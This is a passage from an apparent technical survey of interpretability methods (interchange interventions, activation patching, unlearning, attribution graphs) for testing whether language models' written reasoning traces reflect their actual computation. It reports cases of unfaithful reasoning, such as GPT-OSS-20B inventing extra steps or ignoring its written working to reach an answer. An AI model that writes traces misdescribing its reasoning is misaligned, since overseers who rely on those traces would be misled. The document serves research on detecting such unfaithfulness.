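The proof has two main conditions. First, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this almost always holds before training for transformers, the design behind most language models, if we ignore rounding. Second, for every layer and every possible output, some activation at that layer must produce that output. This condition can fail in a model with a very large vocabulary, though this seems rare in practice.

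Three other conditions must hold. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with all possible texts. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and a spare neuron in each layer. Finally, it must already solve the task.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network works out the hypotenuse of a right triangle and then adds the three sides. The proof builds a map like this:

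1. The map recodes each ordinary activation as a new list of numbers, chosen so that every single number in the list identifies the whole input. There are enough real numbers to do this. One of them stands for the hypotenuse, and for legs of 5 and 12 it counts as 13.
2. A researcher replaces that number with the one from a triangle with legs of 6 and 8. The list is now a mixture, in which one number identifies the second triangle and the rest identify the first. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map is still free to translate it back into any activation that isn't already taken.
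3. The mixture contains enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer, which is 5 + 12 + 10 = 27. The map translates it into an activation from which the network answers 27. The second condition guarantees that there is one.

Doing this for every mixture and every layer gives a perfect score, even if the network has never computed a hypotenuse. The map works as a huge lookup table that computes the algorithm's answers itself, so the network only has to turn the final activation into "27".

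### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one using unfinished sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the correct next word is "Juana". The hypothesis had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the most flexible maps were themselves invertible neural networks.

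With these maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage before and after. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the maps aligned the algorithm with them too.

This is consistent with the condition that the network must solve the task, because that condition matters only when nothing is swapped. In that case, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, but after a swap the map can supply the answer.

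Sutter and colleagues also used a small network whose task was to compare two pairs of objects. Its answers are true or false, so guessing would get about half right, but the most complex map scored over 80 per cent before the network was trained. The hypothesis that the network stores a copy of the first object, however, stayed at about 50 per cent even after training. The researchers think their map was too small to extract the copy, so maps that exist in theory can still be hard to find.

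### What a linear map assumes

This proof doesn't work if the map must be linear, such as a rotation. A linear map applies the same rule to all activations, so it can't assign each mixture its own answer. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has only 120 adjustable angles, however many pairs of inputs there are.

But this restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The test could miss a variable stored along a curve. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, while the flexible maps scored almost perfectly at every layer. Perhaps the network had already merged the two comparisons by the third layer, or it still held them separately in a form that no rotation could isolate. The flexible maps' high scores don't show which explanation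 is right, because these maps could have scored well either way.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is consistent with linear storage because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. The lack of counterexamples only modestly supports the hypothesis that language models store causal variables linearly, because most researchers have searched with linear maps.

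Researchers could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only at the end. This suggests that a simple map's success depends on what the model has learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it, though it led to some useful checks, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise.

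Testing the map on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map's accuracy was low, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Such a failure is evidence against the map, but the network might still contain the variable in a form that a simpler map could find.

A third check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. A high score there shows that the map can pass even when the network has learned nothing. Subtracting the untrained score as a baseline would be a mistake, though, because the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. This may be because their activations had come to point in similar directions, which makes information harder for the map to extract.

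### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap along a single direction can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A network that copies a number is enough to show the problem. From an input $x$ it computes

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x,$$

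and it outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. Here $h_3$ carries the answer. The first number, $h_1$, changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always zero.

With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the internal numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's answer, as the hypothesis predicts, but the swap left $h_3$ unchanged. Instead, it used the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to make $h_2$ nonzero.

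Makelov and colleagues reported a similar case in GPT-2, an older language model. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these results illusions. Makelov and colleagues had tested for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checking whether the effect of the swap shrank. Wu and colleagues applied this test to $h_3$, the direction that does carry the answer. The output after the swap fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test rejected a correct explanation.

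That calculation depends on a choice of scale. If we stretch the remaining direction back to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, the swap gives 5 again and $h_3$ passes, but so does the misleading direction. Without stretching, the output for the misleading direction falls to 2.6, which makes that direction look better than the correct one. Neither version of the comparison identifies the misleading direction in this example, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt the comparison.

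They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, interchange intervention accuracy was between 0 and 4.2 per cent, while the model got 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a swap shifted the gap between the two names' scores, but a large shift can leave the answer unchanged. Judged by interchange intervention accuracy, the usual standard, the search had not found a convincing explanation that could be called an illusion.

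The copying network still shows that a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information, and the direction does work for someone who only wants to control the output. But it doesn't explain how the network normally copies a number, because $h_2$ plays no part in that process.

### Carrying the one

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found stronger examples. They start from two directions in a network, one that separates the inputs into two groups and another that controls some output. If the groups are distinct enough, a linear map can join the two directions, and swaps then behave as if the first controlled the second. They prove this for linear maps in general, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

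To test this, they chose a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They found a linear map whose swaps made gender appear to control the verb, even though the model's ordinary output contradicts this.

Their second case was more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and other researchers had suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model does store this, swapping the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

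Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but the swaps worked well after the researchers let the map also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. Yet deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry wouldn't do. This shows that the map can succeed for a hypothesis that must be wrong.

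### States that the network never reaches

In the copying network, no input produces the internal state (3, 2, 1). Swapped activations have this problem for much the same reason as edited text. The combination of numbers may be new even when each number is within its usual range.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily a swap can create activations that the network wouldn't normally produce. If a network's activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem. The paper also found that three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, all moved activations away from their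 usual distribution.

Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the unusual state. It may do no harm if they ignore the unusual part or respond only to whether a number is positive or negative. But it makes the test misleading in another of the paper's constructed networks. That network has three units that can each push the decision towards class A, and ordinary class A inputs use only the first two. Adding the average difference between the classes to class B inputs changes the decision to A as intended. For one of those inputs, however, only the third unit is active, so the result wrongly appears to confirm how the network recognises class A.

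An unusual state can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. This is hard to rule out because nobody can test every context. The paper offers a partial remedy, adding a term to the search that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. On synthetic data, this reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. Alignments found this way also transferred better to classes of input left out of the search. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a weak pull reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. However, a state close to natural ones can still activate the wrong unit.

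### Backups that hide a cause

Redundancy can also make a swap test fail when the hypothesis is right, because a second copy of the hypotenuse may keep the answer at 30. The backup may even be a component that stays inactive until an earlier one changes, which researchers call self-repair. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work showing that swapping whole components in large language models can miss real causes for this reason.

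Suppose a component adds 4 points to the right answer's lead over its closest rival. A researcher removes it, and a backup component contributes 3 points that it wasn't adding before. The lead falls by only 1 point, so the component looks a quarter as important as it was. Holding the later components at their original values would reveal the full effect, but it could put the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

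In the test of carrying the one, deleting the two coordinates had little effect, but the model might have compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. Accuracy fell to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when random pairs of coordinates were deleted, with a spread of 0.13 points. The difference is about two and a half times that spread, so the two coordinates may have had some small role. *Parasite Features* therefore treats the deletion as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use them.

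### More than one algorithm fits

Even without a misleading map, two different algorithms can fit one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network small enough to search thoroughly, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network decides whether exactly one of two statements is true. One way is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

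The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such parts, averaging about 536 consistent interpretations each.

This problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations would fit a language model.

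For many purposes, an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But a reasoning trace is meant to describe the particular steps the model took. If two incompatible sets of steps both score 100 per cent, the score can't show which set the trace should describe.

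The paper also suggests requiring more of an explanation, for instance that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Causal scrubbing imposes a requirement like this by randomising whatever is irrelevant under the hypothesis. An alignment that ignores a second working copy of a variable might then fail.

### What a finite set of interventions can establish

Researchers can rarely try every swap. If they try 1,000 random swaps and all succeed, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of swaps drawn in the same way would fail. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of swap, and the failures could all involve one rare but important case.

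Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe a way to get a stronger guarantee. Researchers start with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the existing data. They choose an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all permitted interventions, including those nobody ran.

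The permitted interventions are those within a set limit, such as changing at most two variables. Several explanations may remain, but they can differ only in what they predict for interventions beyond that limit. Establishing this is useful when researchers can't find a unique explanation.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. After training on 60,000 images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit so that its colour and shape no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, and from colour-based labels equally often. Testing on more images of the original kind could not have revealed this. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a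 network perceived.

The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates, which is a demanding assumption for a language model. In some tests, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so certificates about that unit could be wrong without any warning. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random refuted 69 per cent of these certificates. This check is worthwhile and takes little work, but the other 31 per cent passed all twenty interventions. The method also can't make a search with unrestricted maps reliable, because some map would fit any results.

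### Reading a reported accuracy

Suppose a paper reports 95 per cent interchange intervention accuracy for the hypothesis that a network computes the hypotenuse. A reader first needs to know which map the researchers used to match the network's activations to the hypothesis. If the map was itself a many-layer network, the accuracy is very weak evidence until they show that the same kind of map does badly on an untrained network. If the map was a rotation, the accuracy is stronger evidence, though the rotation could still have combined two unrelated directions in the activations.

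The paper should also report the score that a location with no effect on the output would have received. It helps to test a hypothesis that must be false, as *Parasite Features* did by shifting sums by amounts other than ten. If the map can make the hypotenuse appear to change the perimeter by twice the correct amount, its success with the correct amount isn't convincing.

The last thing to check is which triangles the researchers used to test the map. New pairs of triangles that were already used to fit the map are a weak test, because it may have memorised their side lengths. The paper should report accuracy on side lengths that were not used to fit the map.

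## Intervening on the activations and weights behind a stated step

To run a swap test, researchers usually have to guess an algorithm and then search the network for its variables. A model's reasoning trace makes both jobs easier because it supplies the hypothesis, and the words that state a step are at known positions in the text. Researchers can replace the activations at those positions directly, without fitting an alignment map that might compute the answers itself.

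Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied interchange interventions in this way to traces written by two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

### Following invented names

Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", using made-up words so that the model can't know any answers from training. It then gives a starting name and between two and six relations to follow. The model writes each name it reaches after "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, then gives its answer. Suppose the facts include these:

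- The dax of Miv is Grunkum.
- The lorp of Grunkum is Teshel.
- The lorp of Balnip is Corvat.

Asked for the lorp of the dax of Miv, the model should write Grunkum, then Teshel, and answer Teshel. To test step 1, the researchers do the following:

1. They change the first fact to "The dax of Miv is Balnip" and run the model on the new prompt. It writes "Step 1: Balnip", and they save the activations at that name in one layer.
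2. They go back to the original prompt and trace, stop after "Step 1: Grunkum", and put the saved activations in place of the ones at "Grunkum". The text still reads "Grunkum".
3. They let the model write the rest, always taking its most likely next token.

If the model answers Corvat, its answer has flipped to the target, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call the step causally load-bearing. The original prompt includes the third fact so that the model can get from Balnip to Corvat. They tested only traces with the right format and answer, which left 224 of 250 problems for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one.

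The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the main intervention at layer 8 of 36.

| What the researchers changed | Result | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the stated step | 76.9% flipped to the target | |
| The same activations, inserted at a random place outside the step | 11.3% flipped to the target | Whether these activations produce the target from anywhere |
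| Activations for a name from another problem | 1 to 15% gave that name | Whether the model copies any name inserted at the step |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% flipped | Whether the program works properly |
| Activations at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% flipped to the target | How often the method works on information the model needs |
| The name in the text of the trace | 88.2% flipped to the target | How patching compares with text editing |

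The random-position control is the most important one, because the saved activations contain information about Balnip that the model might have picked up wherever they were inserted. It did so about one time in nine, so most of the effect depends on inserting the activations at the step itself. The control with a name from another problem rules out simple copying for most steps, but not for the last step of each chain, where the stated name is also the answer and the model only has to copy it. Last steps make up a quarter of the steps in the full set of problems and half of the steps in the two-step problems.

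Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83 per cent as a ceiling and report that the stated steps reach about 96 per cent of it, but 76.9 divided by 83 is 93 per cent, which is still high.

### Does text editing overstate the effect?

On the same items, 111 answers flipped to the target only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a difference of 97 items, or 11.4 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a step matters, and advise treating its scores as upper bounds. They suggest that after an edit the model may simply be rereading a transcript that is no longer coherent.

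But in an ordinary run, too, a step affects the answer through the model rereading the transcript. A model that reads "Balnip" and goes on to Corvat is using the written step. The 11.4 points show that the two methods disagree, and there are good reasons to doubt the patch.

Each layer of a language model reads the previous layer's activations at earlier positions. A patch at layer 8 leaves the activations at "Grunkum" in lower layers unchanged, so later positions can still get the old name from those layers. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch may also cover only part of the old one. The control on the underlying fact suggests how much such problems matter. The names are invented, so the model can get the fact only from the prompt, yet patching it failed 17 per cent of the time. If patching fails that often on a fact the model must use, it could fail nearly as often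 on a reasoning step the model uses.

Some of the information may also be stored outside the stated words. Im and colleagues studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a response whose wording they kept fixed. They patched activations at whitespace in one model, and at line breaks and punctuation in another. This recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as patching the same number of random tokens. A patch that covers only the name "Grunkum" would miss anything stored at the line break after it.

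A different doubt is that patching at layer 8 may do much the same thing as replacing the word in the text. In the earliest layers, activations still mostly represent the word itself, so patching them is close to editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge this and therefore report layer 8 as their main result. But layer 4 gave almost the same score, 78.3 per cent, and the effect was gone by layer 20.

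The smaller model scored lower, reaching 54.8 per cent at its best middle layer. Its score fell from 68.4 per cent on two-step problems to 29.7 per cent on six-step problems, while the larger model's stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the smaller model's trace becomes narration as problems get longer.

Ordinary mistakes could produce the same decline. After a patch at step 1 of 6, the model has to get five more lookups right to reach the target. If it gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will reach the target only 59 per cent of the time, even if it always uses the patched step. This model made many mistakes, since fewer than half of its original traces were usable. Its text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points higher across the same range, so that score must have fallen steeply too. The wrong answers could help separate the two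 explanations, because a model that isn't using its trace should keep its original answer, while one that makes a wrong lookup should usually give some other name.

At best, the result covers one artificial task and two small models from the same family. The larger model clearly uses most of the names it writes down, in a task where writing them down is a sensible way to get the answer.

### When a text edit has less effect than a patch

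Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found the opposite pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, it started with 111 and added 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed a digit in its working, for example turning "511 + 30 =" into "611 + 30 =", and checked whether it wrote 641 next. The model followed the changed number 39.3 per cent of the time, averaged over five kinds of step, and about half the time at the last point before the final output, where it only had to copy the sum.

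For the second addition in the trace, editing the text produced the predicted number in only 21.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers made the same change by patching activations somewhere between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly gave the predicted number. Patches in earlier or later layers mostly did not change the original answer.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the early layers detect the error and that later layers then rely less on the altered number. To test this, they recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other, unedited sums and forced it to use those weights while reading the edited trace. The model now followed the changed number 73.3 per cent of the time. When the weights came from edited sums instead, it did so 14.7 per cent of the time, so fixing the weights alone was not enough to produce the increase.

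This is strong evidence that editing a step's text can fail to change the answer even when the model normally uses that step. Forcing the attention weights is an unusual intervention, but it keeps the flow of information close to that of an unedited run. The result also means that text-editing scores aren't always upper bounds. GPT-OSS-20B can do these sums without the written steps and can easily detect that 111 + 400 isn't 611. An invented name doesn't look wrong on its own, so a model can check it only against the prompt.

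Kang and colleagues also let the model keep writing after an inserted error and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 44 cases and carried it through to a wrong answer in two. In the other 14, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by inventing an extra step that made the wrong number fit or by ignoring its written working. These 14 traces are unfaithful, but the inserted error may have caused the unfaithfulness.

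### Moving the reasoning into a run without any

In another group of experiments, researchers take activations from a reasoning trace and insert them while the model answers the same question directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with school maths problems. They took the activation at a single token of the trace and inserted it at the end of a prompt with the instruction to give only the answer.

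Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of the problems when it answered directly and 84.6 per cent with a trace. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those that the model had got wrong with its trace, but each problem got many attempts. The researchers tried every token in about half of the layers, so a trace of 180 tokens in this 32-layer model gives nearly 3,000 patches. A single patch worked 18 to 33 per cent of the time on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7 per cent of the patches still worked.

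When a patch made the model write out full reasoning, despite the instruction not to, the answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent when the model produced only a short answer. Activations from early in the trace and from verbs worked best, while those from numbers used in calculations were among the worst. Many successful patches may therefore have transferred a tendency to reason step by step, which let the model solve the problem afresh, rather than the solution itself. Mehrafarin and colleagues say that the activations contain "task-solving information", a phrase broad enough to include such a tendency.

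Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the work to 25 tasks. For each question, they sorted the trace's activations by whether patching them in gave the right answer. They averaged each group and subtracted half of the "wrong" average from the "right" one. They then rotated the activation at the end of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. With ordinary reasoning, the models scored 69 and 77 per cent respectively.

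The method uses the correct answer to build the direction. On a yes/no question whose answer is yes, it collects the activations that make the model say yes, and their average may represent little more than "yes". This can't fully explain the arithmetic results, because the models often wrote short calculations before answering. But a direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen, about the same as with no intervention.

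Both studies show that inserting information from the trace's activations into another run can lead to the right answer. They don't show that the model used that information in the original run. The lookup experiment comes closer to showing that it did, because it changes a step within the model's own reasoning and leaves the rest in place.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested for both presence and use in a half-billion-parameter model. They first copied the outputs of attention heads (the separate attention components in each layer) from runs with reasoning into runs where the model answered directly. Copying one head at a time did little, but copying a selected set together moved the model's predictions towards those it made after reasoning. They then set the selected heads' outputs to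 zero while the model reasoned. Its accuracy on 32 arithmetic word problems fell from 65.6 per cent to zero, whereas disabling random heads reduced it to 37.5 per cent.

So the model needs these heads, but it also needs them for bare sums without any reasoning. On those sums, disabling them lowered accuracy from 34.4 to 9.4 per cent, while disabling random heads had no effect. Dura and colleagues accept that the heads support several functions, including the format of the final answer. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the model uses any particular step.

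### Removing what the reasoning contributes

Researchers can also take information out of a run with reasoning and see whether the answer suffers. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the reasoning text with ones from a run without that text. They measured the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer, $D_{\text{trace}}$, and the drop after the same operation on an equal number of random other tokens, $D_{\text{control}}$. Their score for each layer is

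$$\frac{D_{\text{trace}} - D_{\text{control}}}{D_{\text{trace}} + D_{\text{control}}},$$

with negative values and very small effects set to zero. If the two drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.5.

Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on average over 20 yes/no questions, although the same model used about three quarters of its stated steps in the lookup task. The results probably conflict mainly because the text in this experiment wasn't the model's own reasoning. It consisted of facts and other notes supplied with the dataset, which the model may not have needed. Scores were also near zero on another ten questions about common misconceptions, but there the "reasoning" was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", which contains nothing for an answer to depend on.

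Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that a low score in a later layer doesn't prove that the model bypassed the text, because it may already have moved the information to other positions. Their summary table also gives phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B identical values in every column, which looks like a copying error. The test is designed to measure whether models use their own traces, but these results are weak evidence on that question.

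Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, remove concepts instead of positions. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They compare the features active at the answer position when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. Then they remove the shared features from the direct run and measure the effect on the answer $\hat{y}$:

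$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r'),$$

where $r$ is the original activation and $r'$ is the activation without the shared features.

In five models, removing the features shared by both runs lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features active in only one run. The amount of overlap between the two runs' features poorly predicted the size of this effect. Some of the important features matched nothing in the written reasoning.

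This shows that the direct answer depends on the shared features, but a model could pass the test without using its trace. It might work out the answer from the question in the same way whether or not it has written any reasoning. The same features would then be active in both runs, and removing them would damage the answer. A large $\Delta p$, which Wang and colleagues call a sign of faithfulness, is better evidence that the model reaches its answer in a similar way with and without a trace. Someone would still have to check whether the trace describes that process correctly.

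### Unlearning what a step says

Every intervention so far leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can often recall a fact from memory after it is removed from the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the weights instead.

Suppose a model says that a suit of armour conducts electricity, and its trace includes the sentence "Steel conducts electricity". The researchers train a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. Then they ask the copy the original question and tell it to answer without writing any reasoning. If it now says no, the knowledge behind the sentence probably supported the original answer. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each sentence in the trace, and count the trace as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer. A finer score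 records how much probability the original answer $y$ loses after they unlearn sentence $i$:

$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*}),$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)*}$ is the altered copy.

This test checks whether the trace matches what the model's weights contain, so it is useful for detecting accurate reasoning that the model writes after settling on an answer. Editing the trace can't detect such reasoning. The test can't show whether the model used the trace, because the altered copy's input doesn't include it.

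The test applies only to questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, a condition of the method that Zaman and Srivastava also note. This excludes questions on which writing the trace changed the answer, which are the clearest cases of a model using its text.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. They compared unlearning with a version of the adding-mistakes test that counts a trace as faithful if the added mistake changes the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of traces counted as faithful under unlearning, then the percentage under adding mistakes.

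| Model | ARC Challenge (science) | OpenBookQA (science) | Sports | StrategyQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning gave a higher faithfulness score than editing the text in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues suggest that editing the text may underestimate faithfulness. But the two tests measure different things, so a model could score high on one and low on the other with both scores being accurate.

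### Damage to other knowledge

Changing the weights to remove one fact can easily harm others, and a model that has become generally worse will change its answers whether or not it relied on that fact. To limit this damage, Tutek and colleagues changed only one weight matrix in each layer, of a kind that earlier research had linked to stored facts. During training, they penalised the copy if its predictions on steps from other questions moved away from the original model's. They also unlearned only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because the models otherwise tended to lose the ability to write reasoning.

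Unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentence by 19 to 72 per cent on average, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, between 94.8 and 99.5 per cent of answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

These are good controls, but a trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so small amounts of damage add up. The traces had about five sentences each. In the worst case, Mistral on the sports questions, unlearning a sentence changed 5.2 per cent of unrelated answers. If each unlearned sentence had that chance of changing the answer by accident, about 23 per cent of traces would pass by accident, compared with the 45 per cent that did pass. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, the same estimate is 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. Damage to other knowledge therefore can't explain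 most of the results, though it may explain a fair part of some.

Some sentences also state the answer. Unlearning "so the answer is steel" could make the word "steel" less likely without affecting any knowledge about electricity, and the whole trace would then pass the test. Tutek and colleagues have some evidence that unlearning often changes more than the probability of the answer word. They had the altered models generate new reasoning in cases where the answer had changed. In 67 to 94 per cent of these cases, another language model judged that the new trace supported a different answer from the old one. This shows that the altered model's reasoning supports its new answer, but that could also happen if the answer changed first and the model then produced reasoning to fit it.

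A trace that fails the test may still be faithful. The unlearning may not have worked, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer, for example if it also remembered that knights avoid thunderstorms. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as a lower bound. Missed cases do lower the percentages, but accidental changes raise them. They also found that answers changed more often when unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935, and took this as a sign that traces are generally faithful. Stronger training also does more damage, which could explain part of the correlation.

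Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied how the unlearning test relates to tests that edit the text. They trained three models to produce traces that scored better on one kind of test, then scored the traces on the others. Training for the unlearning score improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training for a text-based score improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48, but usually only slightly. With the best text-based target, the share of steps whose unlearning changed the answer rose by about four percentage points on one dataset and less than three on the other.

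Sun and colleagues also point out that unlearning can target only knowledge stated in the trace, so, like text editing, it can't detect a hint the trace omits.

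## Comparing the written steps with a traced computation

To find a step that a model carried out but didn't write down, researchers need an account of the computation that doesn't rely on the reasoning trace. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that produces such an account for a single prompt, in the form of an attribution graph. It used the method to check what one of its models had written about its own arithmetic.

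### Drawing the graph

Besides attention, each layer of a typical language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position in the text. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to match the MLPs' outputs, instead of reconstructing its own input, with few active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

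The substitute is only approximate. In an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which left out the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes" and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

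$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. A program removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

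The error nodes guarantee an exact match on the chosen prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. A substitute network can reach the same output as the original by different steps, as with the two Catalan programs. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the same features in the original network.

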